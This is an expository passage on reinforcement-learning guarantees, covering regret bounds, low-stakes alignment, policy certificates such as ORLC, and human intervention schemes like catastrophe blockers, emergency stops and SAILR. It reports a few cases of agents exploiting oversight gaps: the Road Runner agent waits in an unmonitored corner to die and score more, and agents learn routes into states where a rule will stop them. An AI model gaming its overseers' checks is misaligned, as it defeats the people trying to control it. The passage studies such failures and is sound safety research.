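In the clinic no single gap can exceed 1. In many physical systems, however, there is no such ceiling, and the quantity that matters for safety is often the peak, the largest deviation that ever occurs. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, shows that regret and the peak can recommend opposite designs. The setting comes from adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems whose behaviour is partly unknown:

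xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

Here x is the deviation from a target and starts at 0, u is the controller's correction, and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The constant a, which determines how a deviation grows or shrinks by itself, lies between −D and D. Ho assumes that an opponent picks a and the disturbances to do the most harm, and proves that the smallest peak deviation any controller can guarantee is 1 + D. The controller that achieves this tracks all values of a that fit the data so far and acts as if the middle one were true.

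With D = 4, the guaranteed peak is 5. In the worst case, a disturbance first moves x from 0 to 1. The controller learns nothing about a from this move, because a was multiplied by zero. The middle value is still 0, so the controller does nothing, and if a is 4, a second disturbance takes x to 5. The controller can work out a exactly from that jump, and from then on it keeps x between −1 and 1.

To show that low regret permits an unlimited peak, Ho adds deliberate pushes to this controller. They grow larger and further apart, coming for instance at steps 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The regret here is the number of steps on which the deviation exceeds a threshold slightly above 1, since a controller that knew a would have no such steps. The regret is at most a fixed constant plus three steps per push. With this spacing, only four pushes occur in the first million steps, and the regret after T steps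 grows very slowly, like log log T. The peak still grows without limit because the pushes do.

The second half of the result shows that the best controller for the peak can have regret proportional to T. The loss at each step is now the size of the deviation. Suppose D = 4, a = 1, and a single disturbance moves x to 0.2. The controller still takes 0 as its middle value and does nothing, so x stays at 0.2. This observation fits every value of a between −4 and 4, because a disturbance of at most 1 could account for the difference. The controller therefore learns nothing, and x stays at 0.2 forever. A controller that knew a would have had a loss of 0.2 only once, so the regret after T steps is 0.2(T − 1).

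The two halves use different costs, but Ho shows that the conflict remains when both use the size of the deviation as the cost. With suitably sized pushes, the regret is then of order √T and the peak deviation is still unlimited. The low-regret controller is an artificial construction, so although the result shows that a regret bound does not rule out unlimited peaks, it does not show how ordinary learning algorithms behave. The constant deviation of 0.2 might also be harmless in practice.

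The exact solution covers a single variable, which the controller observes perfectly and can correct by any amount without penalty. Ho leaves the exact answer for several variables open and does not claim that exploration is always harmful against an opponent. The best controller may explore when the aim is to limit an accumulated quadratic cost.

### When a total is enough

A limit on total loss is enough if no small number of decisions matters much. Christiano uses this condition in *low stakes alignment* to define a restricted version of the problem of making AI systems do what people want. A situation is low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly in such a situation, retraining changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

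The formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can change the expected value of the whole future if the system makes every later decision as a well-aligned system would. The second, k, is the delay, measured in decisions, before the system can learn from a decision. The goal is for the system's total value after T decisions to fall short of the aligned system's by at most the order of ρk√T.

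In the clinic, ρ is one cure if each decision affects only one patient. If the agent learns each result ten patients late, the limit is of order 10√T, which is about 316 lost cures for 1,000 patients and 10,000 for a million patients, or 1% of the million. A health service that counts cures could accept this loss, but the patients who received B might not, because a single decision mattered a great deal to them.

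Because ρ includes all later consequences, the condition also excludes decisions that can destroy all the value at stake. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions worth one point each, and any one of them could destroy all the value. Then ρ is 10,000, and even with k = 1 the limit is on the order of a million points, which is a hundred times the total value at stake, so the bound is vacuous.

Christiano argues for the goal by replacing the system's decisions one at a time with aligned ones. The total shortfall is then the sum of the losses from each replacement, which has the same form as regret, so methods for limiting regret apply. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, has a √T regret bound when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for them but has no proof. The argument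 also assumes that the training objective correctly measures the value of each decision, which is the part of the problem he wants to isolate.

A situation can be low-stakes in this sense and still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world whose institutions allow large changes only in tiny steps spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand the individual steps, because nobody would recognize any of them as a loss.

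## Bounds announced before each episode

A policy certificate is a bound that an agent announces before an episode begins. Dann and colleagues, who introduced the idea, require the agent to state the policy it is about to use, an interval that should contain the policy's return (the return certificate), and a number that the policy's gap should not exceed (the optimality certificate). If patients differ, the agent first sees the next patient's details, called the context, and the certificates apply to patients with those details.

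The two figures can differ widely. At the start, an agent about to give the standard treatment could announce a return of exactly 0.60, but it could not rule out a gap of up to 0.40.

### What a certificate has to satisfy

An agent that always announced a cure rate between 0 and 1 and a gap of at most 1 would never be wrong, but it would be useless. The formal definition therefore limits the size of the certificates as well as requiring them to be true. An algorithm has an IPOC bound F (the letters stand for "individual policy certificates") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it meets both of these conditions:

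1. In every episode k, the return certificate contains the return of πₖ, and the optimality certificate εₖ is at least as large as the gap Δₖ.
2. The optimality certificates are small overall. In the cumulative version, ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ F(T, δ) for every number of episodes T. In the mistake version, at most F(ε, δ) episodes have a certificate above ε, for every ε > 0.

The definition also requires the return interval to be no wider than εₖ. This doesn't make the definition harder to satisfy, because any upper limit on the best return is also an upper limit on the current policy's return.

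The failure probability δ covers the whole run. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of clinics using such an algorithm should never see a false certificate, however many patients they treat. If each certificate instead had at least a 95% chance of being right, a clinic could expect up to 50 false ones among 1,000 patients.

When condition 1 holds, the sum of the gaps cannot exceed the sum of the certificates, so the cumulative version gives a regret bound of the same size. The mistake version gives a uniform-PAC bound, because any episode with a gap above ε also has a certificate above ε. Integrating over all tolerances, as before, shows that the mistake version also implies a cumulative bound, and hence a regret bound. But a cumulative bound does not imply a mistake bound, just as a regret bound does not imply a uniform-PAC bound, because large certificates can recur forever if they become rare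 enough.

Either version also lets a user find a good policy and stop. If the first T certificates add up to at most √(CT), their average is at most √(C/T), and so is the smallest of them. By episode C/ε², the agent has therefore announced a gap of at most ε. In a task where all episodes are alike, the user can keep the policy that came with that certificate. The user doesn't need to choose ε before learning starts.

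The clinic's optimistic agent nearly has a mistake bound already. Before each patient arrives, it can announce the width of the chosen treatment's interval as an upper limit on the gap. The earlier count of about 15/ε² then applies to these certificates too, although a full proof needs wider intervals.

Under the last-iterate guarantee of Liu and colleagues, the gap in episode k stays below something like c/√k, which is also a bound known in advance. It depends only on k, so it would be the same for a clinic whether its treatments differed greatly or barely at all. A certificate computed from the data can fall faster than this bound, and it can rise when the agent is about to try something unfamiliar.

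### An earlier idea: learners that can answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had already described learners that report whether they know an answer. For each input, a KWIK learner (named after the paper's title) must either predict the output to within a fixed accuracy ε or answer "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome and can learn from it. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a limit B(ε, δ). These requirements must hold even if an opponent chooses the inputs, which suits reinforcement learning because the states an agent meets depend on its earlier choices.

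Their opening example shows how such a learner avoids getting stuck. An agent can take any of three routes through a network. It knows certain features of each road section but not how these features determine the cost. Suppose it takes the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a formula that matches every cost it has seen. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent keeps taking the middle route forever, although one of the others costs 12. A KWIK learner instead checks whether the observations determine each section's cost. They don't for one section of the cheapest route, so the learner marks that section as unknown, assumes for now that it is free, and tries it. The cost formula has three unknown weights, so without noise the agent can take a route that isn't the cheapest at most three times.

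The limit on "I don't know" answers is larger when outcomes are noisy. To learn one cure rate to within 0.05, with a failure probability of 0.05, a KWIK learner may answer "I don't know" 738 times. The clinic gets no figure during those 738 patients, though the simple interval would have given the rate to within 0.10 after 200. After that, the guarantee doesn't require the estimate to improve. Dann and colleagues regard IPOC as in a sense a generalization of KWIK, which only requires the algorithm to declare whether it will meet one threshold fixed in advance. An IPOC certificate gives a figure in every episode, and that figure has to shrink.

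A learner that must never be wrong can have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a treatment works exactly when a patient has every attribute on some unknown list, drawn from n yes-or-no attributes. Li and colleagues point out that a learner allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes on such problems, whereas a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know" answers. For n = 40, that is 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers. An agent that predicts which patients will respond and certifies each prediction faces the same difficulty, because it may announce a small certificate only when every list that still fits the data leads to the same prediction. It could make very few mistakes and still have to announce large certificates roughly a million times.

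### How ORLC computes a certificate

Dann and colleagues see two obstacles to obtaining certificates by adding a separate evaluation method to an existing learning algorithm. First, most evaluation methods assume that the policy was chosen before the data were collected, but a learning agent computes its policy from those same data. Second, evaluating the current policy gives no information about the best one. To find the best return this way, the agent would have to evaluate every policy, which is impractical even for small problems.

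An optimistic agent already has an upper limit on the best return, because it uses one to choose its actions. It lacks only a lower limit on the return of its own policy. ORLC, short for "optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates", computes both from the same model. It works on finite Markov decision processes in which the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode. Before each episode it does the following:

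1. It updates its model. For each state and action it records the number of tries, the average reward, and how often each next state followed.
2. It works backwards from the last step and computes two values for each state and action:

   upper value = average reward + expected upper value of the next state + ψ

   lower value = average reward + expected lower value of the next state − ψ

The margin ψ shrinks as the agent gains experience with that state and action. Values are limited to the range from 0 to the number of remaining steps.
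3. In each state it selects the action with the highest upper value, and assigns that action's upper and lower values to the state.
4. It announces this policy and two certificates, then runs the episode. The return certificate is the interval between the lower and upper values of the starting state, and the optimality certificate is the width of that interval.

As long as the margins are wide enough,

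lower value ≤ return of πₖ ≤ best return ≤ upper value,

so the gap cannot exceed the difference between the outer two. The upper value refers to the best policy and the lower value to the policy that the agent is about to use.

The certificate weights uncertainty at later steps by the agent's probability of reaching them. Suppose treatment takes two visits, and after the first, 80% of patients have had a mild reaction and 20% a severe one. The agent has seen many mild cases, for which its upper and lower values differ by 0.1, but few severe ones, for which they differ by 0.6. If the margin at the first visit is 0.05, the certificate for a new patient is 2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.30. Severe cases contribute 0.12 of this and mild cases 0.08, although severe cases are a quarter as common.

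The lower value is harder to justify than the upper one. An ordinary confidence interval is for a fixed quantity, such as the best return from a given state, but the return of the current policy depends on the data the agent used to choose that policy. The usual remedy allows for any error in the whole set of estimated transition probabilities, which widens the interval by a factor of about √S. ORLC instead starts from the value of the best policy, which is fixed, and subtracts an allowance for the gap between that value and the current policy's value. The gap is at most the difference between the upper and lower values at the next step, which the agent has just calculated.

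### Certificates in the clinic

The clinic has one state and one decision per patient, so each treatment's upper and lower values are the ends of its interval. Suppose the agent has given A to 100 patients, of whom 72 recovered, and A still has the highest upper end. The simple 95% interval runs from 0.584 to 0.856. Before the next patient arrives, the agent therefore announces a cure rate in that range and a gap of at most 0.27, though the true gap is zero. After 750 cures in 1,000 patients, the announced bound on the gap falls to 0.086.

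| Cures so far under A | Simple interval: cure rate | Simple interval: gap at most | ORLC interval: cure rate | ORLC interval: gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.27 to 1 | 0.73 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 72 of 100 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 to 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 750 of 1,000 | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.086 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 7,500 of 10,000 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.027 | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.049 |

The intervals in the ORLC columns are wider because the simple formula covers only one treatment and a number of patients fixed in advance. An upper limit on the best return requires the intervals for all treatments to be right at the same time, and with two new treatments the chance that at least one is wrong can be 10%. The intervals must also be right after every patient, because a single miss breaks condition 1.

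ORLC deals with both problems in its basic margin,

φ(n) = √( (0.52/n) · (1.4 ln ln n + ln(26SA(H + 1 + S)/δ)) ),

with a maximum of 1. The last logarithm pays for covering all states and actions at once, and the ln ln n term pays for covering all times. For three treatments and δ = 0.05, φ is 0.235 after 100 patients and 0.076 after 1,000, compared with 0.136 and 0.043 for the simple formula. Valid certificates in the clinic are therefore nearly twice as large as the simple ones.

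At this scale, constants can determine whether a certificate is useful. The figures in the table come from a refined version of ORLC in Dann and colleagues' appendix. The simplified version in the main text has the same theoretical guarantee but adds a term of 45SH²φ² to the margin. After 100 patients this term alone is about 2.5, so the certificate would be vacuous.

The certificates in the table only fall, because the agent keeps giving A, but they rise when it explores. Suppose A has cured 150 of 200 patients and B has cured 2 of 6. With the simple formula, A's interval ends at 0.85 and B's runs from 0 to 0.89, so the optimistic agent gives B to the next patient. It announces a gap of at most 0.89, whereas the certificate with A would have been 0.19. The true gap of B is 0.45. If the treatment fails, B's upper end drops to 0.80 and the agent returns to A, with a certificate of 0.19. The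 doctor can see from the jump to 0.89, before the patient takes anything, that this patient's treatment is much less certain than the last one's.

### Why the lower value speeds up learning

Dann and colleagues found that computing certificates also makes the agent learn faster. The reason is the margin ψ, which has to cover the effect on the expected value of errors in the agent's estimated probabilities for the possible next states. These errors have no effect if all those states are equally good, but even small errors matter if the states' values differ greatly. A tight margin should therefore depend on how much the true best values of the next states vary.

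The agent has access only to the upper values, not these best values. The upper values exceed the best values by different amounts in different states, so the agent has to add an allowance for the excess. UCBVI-BF, an earlier algorithm, takes its allowance from a worst-case analysis of its regret, which makes the margins larger than necessary. ORLC can use the lower values instead. The best value of a state is at least the value of the current policy there, which is at least the lower value, so the excess is at most the upper value minus the lower value. This difference shrinks as data come in, and so do the margins. With smaller margins, the agent stops trying poor actions sooner. Zanette and Brunskill found a similar benefit from lower values at about the same time, but without certificates.

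The number of episodes in which ORLC announces a certificate above ε is at most of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

apart from logarithms. Take a problem with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, in which the largest possible gap is 5. For ε = 0.5, without constants and logarithms, the terms are 40,000 and 1,000,000. The first cannot be improved in general, because every algorithm needs about that many episodes on some problem. But the second is 25 times as large here, and it dominates until ε falls to 1/(SH), or 0.02, when both terms reach 25 million. The claim that ORLC is optimal therefore applies only to certificates so small that few real tasks would ever produce them.

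The leading term for UBEV, the uniform-PAC algorithm described earlier, is SAH⁴/ε², which is 25 times as large as ORLC's when H = 5. Some of that difference comes from the setting, not the certificates. UBEV allows transition probabilities to change from step to step. ORLC can handle this only by treating each combination of state and step as a separate state, which multiplies S by H. ORLC's leading term then becomes SAH³/ε², the same rate Steier gives for such problems.

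In their appendix, Dann and colleagues also compared the algorithms on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 4 actions. ORLC reached the best policy much sooner than UCBVI-BF and UBEV when episodes had 10 steps, and by a larger margin when they had 50. Their graphs show single runs, which they describe as typical.

### Patients who differ, and a test of the certificates

A treatment may suit one patient and not another, so a second algorithm, ORLC-SI, uses side information about each episode, called the context, which here is the patient's details. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of the context, estimates the coefficients by least squares, and then computes upper and lower values as ORLC does. The margins depend on how well earlier contexts cover the new one, so the certificate is small for a patient who resembles thousands of earlier patients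 and large for one with an unusual combination of features.

Dann and colleagues tested ORLC-SI in the simulation mentioned earlier, where the mix of cases changed after two million episodes. The task had 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps and contexts of ten numbers. Four of these numbers were usually close to zero before the change and as prominent as the other six during the two million episodes after it. The certificates rose with the gap, and the correlation between the announced certificates and the hidden gaps was 0.94 over the run.

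A correlation shows that two quantities rise and fall together, but not that they are similar in size. Certificates that were always ten times the gap would have a correlation of 1 with it. The appendix reports a more practical measure on a second task, a bandit problem with 40 actions and ten-number contexts, run for eight million episodes. The correlation there was 0.88. Among the episodes with a certificate above 0.2, the true gap was above 0.2 in a little over 42%, so a user who reacted to every such certificate would have been reacting to a gap of 0.2 or less more than half the time. The opposite error is impossible while condition 1 holds, because a gap above 0.2 always comes with a certificate above 0.2.

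A simpler system that only measured how unfamiliar each context is would also have detected the shift after two million episodes. To show that certificates do more, Dann and colleagues ran ORLC on a bandit problem with 100 actions and no contexts. Every episode looks the same in that problem, so a measure of unfamiliarity would never change. The agent still sometimes tried inferior actions, and its certificates rose beforehand.

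ORLC-SI's certificates are valid with high probability, but the theoretical bound on their sum is vacuous for the simulated task. The bound is of order d·√(S³AH⁴T), where d is the number of context variables. With d = 11 and four million episodes, this is about 110 million before constants and logarithms, but the sum would be 20 million if every certificate had its maximum value of 5. The evidence that the certificates are informative therefore comes from the experiment.

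ORLC-SI also has no mistake bound. Dann and colleagues prove this with an example in which two kinds of patient arrive in turn and each of two treatments is best for one kind. Whenever the agent gives the second treatment to a patient of the second kind, the formula slightly widens that treatment's interval for the first kind. Eventually the interval is so wide that the agent gives a patient of the first kind the wrong treatment again, and this happens infinitely often.

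A more serious limitation is that the simulated rewards were linear in the contexts, as the algorithm assumes. If that assumption is false, the certificates can be false too, and the agent cannot detect this. KWIK has the same limitation. Its accuracy guarantee holds only if the true function belongs to the class that the learner considers, and Li and colleagues left the other case open. Steier warns that applying bounds for linear models to arbitrary features from a deep network can give users misplaced confidence. He recommends first fitting linear value estimates to data from a random policy and checking whether their errors on fresh data grow with the length of the episode.

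The simulation also tested an easier kind of shift, one the agent could see in the contexts. Suppose that after 1,000 patients the clinic starts to receive people for whom A works in only 40% of cases, while the standard treatment still cures 60%. Nothing in their records sets them apart. The gap for these patients is 0.20, but the certificate based on the simple interval is still 0.086. After 100 such patients with 40 cures, A's overall record is 790 out of 1,100. The certificate has fallen to 0.082 because it shrinks as data accumulate, even though the gap for these patients is still 0.20.

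### Certificates in games and for trained policies

Later researchers applied the method in other settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) proves an IPOC bound for agents that also observe what would have happened had they taken some of the other actions. The proof uses the same chain of inequalities, with a lower bound on the current policy's return and an upper bound on the best possible return.

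In a two-player game, the natural target is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) studies an agent that learns by playing against itself and keeps upper and lower values as ORLC does. Over K episodes, the averages of these values approach the equilibrium value at a rate of 1/√K. A player can know this value and still play badly. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium value is an even score, but a player who always chooses rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices. The paper therefore constructs what it calls a certified policy, a nested mixture of the policies that the agent used while learning. The mixture is more complicated than an ordinary policy because its next action depends on the history of the game as well as the current state.

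*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) stays closer to the original idea. Its algorithm computes two value estimates in each episode. The difference between them at the starting state is an upper limit, or certificate, on the Nash gap, which measures how far the players' current policies are from an equilibrium. After the last episode, the algorithm returns the policies with the smallest certificate, which is at most the average certificate across episodes. The analysis assumes that the algorithm can find an exact equilibrium of each one-step game, which is difficult in large games.

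For neural networks, some researchers compute the bound only after learning has finished. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) trains a policy first, then runs it unchanged for several episodes and derives a bound from the results. The bound is tight even with relatively few episodes. This is easier than certifying a policy that keeps changing, but it offers no protection during training. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) instead updates its bounds while a neural policy trains. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the bounds became informative within 100,000 steps and widened again when performance fluctuated.

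Steier proposes that users deploy a policy only once its certificate has fallen below the tolerance they want, and collect more data until then. If the clinic set the tolerance at 0.1, treatment A would pass after about 740 patients with the simple intervals and about 2,350 with ORLC's. Those patients have to receive A before the clinic has approved it, so the clinic would first need a supervised trial or data on A from elsewhere.

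## When a person should step in

A doctor who reads a certificate before each patient needs a rule for when to overrule the agent. Suppose that by stepping in she can arrange the best treatment, at a cost c in staff time and delay, expressed in cures. Stepping in saves the gap Δ and costs c, so it is worthwhile when Δ is larger than c. She cannot observe Δ, so she has to go by the certificate ε. The cautious rule is to step in whenever

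ε > c.

If the certificates are valid, this rule limits the loss on every patient to c. The loss is c when the doctor steps in, and when she stays out the gap is at most ε, which is no more than c.

More often the doctor doesn't know the best treatment either and can only offer the standard one. She then needs to know how far the return of the agent's treatment might fall below 0.60. After 72 cures in 100 patients, the simple interval for A starts at 0.584, so switching to the standard treatment could gain at most 0.016, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for stepping in. But the certified gap is 0.27, and a doctor who compared that with the penalty would step in. The right certificate therefore depends on what the person can offer instead.

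Stepping in can itself injure people. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people halt machines, gives the example of an escalator's emergency button, which anyone can press but which can hurt riders. The study also describes two opposite policies. London's railway byelaws discourage false alarms by fining people who use an emergency system without reasonable cause. After a rider's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to press the button, which was meant to prevent missed emergencies.

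### False alarms and missed cases

Loose certificates cause false alarms. If c is 0.1 and the doctor uses the gap to decide when to step in, the certificate for A stays above the threshold for the first 738 patients, or about 2,350 with ORLC's wider intervals, even though the true gap is always zero. If each alarm leads to a review that loses the equivalent of 0.1 cures and then lets A go ahead, the clinic loses the equivalent of 74 cures to reviews that change nothing, or 235 with ORLC.

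A high rate of false alarms can be acceptable. In the 40-action simulation, about 42% of the alarms at a threshold of 0.2 were justified, so the average gap behind an alarm was at least 0.42 × 0.2, or 0.084. A person who could always supply the best action would have gained on average by answering every alarm, provided the effort of each answer counted for less than 0.084.

Invalid certificates cause missed cases, which are harder to notice. Consider again the patients for whom A works in only 40% of cases and whose records look like everyone else's. If they start to arrive after 1,000 ordinary patients, about 1,060 of them will receive A before its overall record is poor enough for the agent to return to the standard treatment. This loses about 212 cures, and the certificate stays below 0.09 throughout. A separate check on recent results would help, because 40 cures among the latest 100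 patients give an interval from 0.26 to 0.54, entirely below 0.60.

### The certificate deadlock

If the clinic turns the alarm into a veto, nobody can receive a treatment unless its certified gap is at most 0.1. With the simple interval, reaching that level takes data from about 738 patients who received the treatment. An untried treatment starts with a certified gap of 1, so the veto blocks it and the agent never collects the data. The clinic then gives the standard treatment forever and loses 150 cures in every 1,000 patients. Even the standard treatment would need an exemption from the veto, because its certified gap starts at 0.40.

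Optimism makes the conflict worse, because it favours little-tried treatments, whose certificates are large. Vetoes also break the earlier limit of about 15/ε² on the number of certificates above ε, which is about 1,500 for certificates above 0.1. That limit holds only if each proposal goes ahead and adds to the agent's data. A veto adds no data, so the agent can keep making the same proposal for one patient after another.

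A test on the return is easier to pass. If the clinic accepts any treatment whose certified cure rate is at least 0.50, treatment A qualifies after about 30 patients, but someone still has to treat those patients before it qualifies.

One option is to set a budget for exploration, a method that has its own theory when the clinic measures losses against a baseline policy. The clinic could let up to 738 patients receive a new treatment and drop it as soon as the upper end of its interval falls below 0.60. If the observed averages stay near the true rates, the agent drops B after 21 patients, with about six fewer cures than the standard treatment would have produced. The largest loss, about 37 cures, comes from a treatment that cures 55% of patients, because the agent needs all 738 patients to rule it out. The clinic can weigh that loss in advance against the hope of a better treatment.

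The clinic could also tell patients that the certificate is large and ask for volunteers. Dann and colleagues suggest something similar for automated customer service, where a company could lower the price whenever the certificate exceeds a threshold. The discount compensates the customer, and the agent keeps learning because it still carries out its policy. But volunteers in a clinic may differ from other patients, in which case their results don't support a certificate for everyone.

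Simulation and data from elsewhere avoid new risks to patients, but both assume that the simulated or outside patients resemble the clinic's own. If another hospital has already given A to 738 people, the clinic's first patient can have a certificate of 0.1, provided that the two populations respond alike and the other hospital didn't reserve A for its healthier patients. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that simulating human behaviour accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

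### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

Saunders and colleagues studied intervention but did not bound the gap. In their method, a person sees each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If an action would be catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. Each decision to block or not to block trains a neural network, the blocker, which later takes over.

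The researchers tested the scheme on three Atari games. Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so they chose one outcome per game to treat as one, in each case an outcome that a person could avert at the last moment. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent, watching every frame for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down. The blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

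| Game | Outcome treated as a catastrophe | Result with the person and then the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. A certificate based on the game score would not have helped in two of the games. In ordinary Pong, a paddle near the bottom of the screen is not a bad outcome. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second.

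That loophole also defeated an early version of the blocker. For a long time the blocker kept deaths rare, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen until the Coyote killed it. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The blocker had probably not learned to recognize danger in that corner, because it looks different from the rest of the screen. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which suggests that small lapses by attentive overseers matter a great deal.

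An agent like the one Saunders and colleagues tested needs a blocker for as long as it learns. Their agent received very large penalties for catastrophes, but nobody blocked it after the first phase, and it never stopped causing them. They traced the problem in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier while it trains on new experience. An agent that was still learning attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes. When the researchers froze its network and made it always take its most probable action, it attempted none.

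Human time is the main obstacle to using the scheme elsewhere. The time needed to train a blocker is

(time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

In Pong, the overseer's time was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Catastrophes took few observations to find because an untrained agent attempts them often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Starting from that agent, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days, and the overseer would have to watch for about 22 hours between catastrophes. Few people could stay alert for that long.

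Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but the mechanism that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. In robotics, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), existing methods generally still leave the operator to monitor the robot, choose when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* has a second agent, which learns alongside the first, decide when to step in, correct the robot and return control, with human takeover as a backstop. This relieves the operator, but the second agent can make mistakes while it learns when to step in.

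### Emergency stops

A simpler intervention is to end the episode. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) analyses an emergency stop that triggers when the agent leaves a permitted set of states, after which the agent receives no further reward. A supervisor can trigger the stop, or a program can do so after observing which states an expert visits. The program doesn't need to know the expert's actions, so a video of the expert may be enough.

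Forbidding states can rule out good policies, but the resulting loss is bounded. For each forbidden state, there is some probability that the expert visits it at least once in an episode. The best remaining policy falls short of the expert's return by at most the sum of these probabilities times H, the number of steps in an episode. In a task with 5 steps, if the probabilities add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 0.1. In exchange, the agent has fewer states to explore. One standard regret bound contains a term that grows with the square of the number of states, so forbidding half of them cuts that term to a quarter.

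If the program has to estimate the probabilities from demonstrations, the guarantee requires a very large number of them. By Ainsworth and colleagues' formula, a task with 10 states and 5 steps needs about 660,000 demonstrations to keep the extra loss from estimation errors below 0.1 with 95% probability. In their experiment on FrozenLake, a small grid puzzle with slippery ice, as few as 10 demonstrations gave very good results.

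They also found that stops speed up learning. On FrozenLake, forbidding half the states barely affected final performance and made learning much faster. In a simulation of a running robot, many agents without stops learned to flip over and scoot along on their backs, whereas agents with stops could never practise this and learned to run. All the experiments were run in simulation and aimed to speed up learning. A stop that triggers only after the agent has left the permitted set comes too late if the first forbidden state is itself harmful.

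### Comparing an action with a backup

SAILR, a method that Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced, steps in before the action. It needs a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, and an estimate of the risk of ending up in an unsafe state. Before each action it calculates

advantage = (estimated risk if the agent takes this action and the backup then takes over) − (estimated risk if the backup takes over now).

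If the advantage exceeds a threshold η, the backup takes over. The name is confusing, because a high "advantage" here means extra risk.

Subtracting the backup's risk matters in situations that are already dangerous. Suppose a very sick patient has a 30% risk of a severe complication under the backup treatment and 32% under the agent's proposal. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 10% would always override the agent for such patients, although the backup is hardly safer. With η = 0.05, SAILR allows the agent's choice because it adds only 0.02 to the risk.

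For learning purposes, the agent treats an intervention as the end of the episode and receives a penalty. An ordinary learning algorithm can then find a policy that avoids interventions, and the designers can eventually remove the safeguard. Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the resulting policy:

- Its risk is at most the estimated risk of the backup, plus an allowance for the threshold and for errors in the risk estimates, plus the amount by which training fell short of the optimum.
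- Its return falls short of any comparator's by at most an amount proportional to how often SAILR would have interrupted that comparator, plus the same training shortfall.

The second bound measures how much the agent can lose by being cautious. If the best policy passes through situations that trigger the backup, the agent may never learn it.

The first bound is weak for long tasks because its allowance is (η + σ)/(1 − γ), where σ measures the error in the risk estimates and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. In the experiments γ was 0.99, which multiplies η and σ by 100. One version used a threshold η of 0.08, so the bound on its risk was at least 8. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound did not limit the risk for that version, and the evidence for its safety comes from the experiments.

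In one simulated task, a point-shaped robot earned reward for circling at speed but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In the other, a running robot had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. During training, SAILR violated these limits far less often than methods that learn under a constraint without a backup, and orders of magnitude less often with the runner. It still earned large returns after training.

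An agent can avoid every violation under supervision without having learned to be safe. For the running robot, Wagener and colleagues also tried a simple rule that looked only one step ahead. It prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once they removed the rule. They think this probably happened because the rule sometimes blocked every available action. In such a state the agent cannot avoid the penalty, so if the route there earns enough reward, it learns to take that route even though it will be stopped.

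### What an agent learns from being stopped

An interruption can also serve as the reward itself. In *RLIF*, short for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback", Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step. They reason that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision hasn't demonstrated good driving, but his braking is a sign that the car should have avoided the situation.

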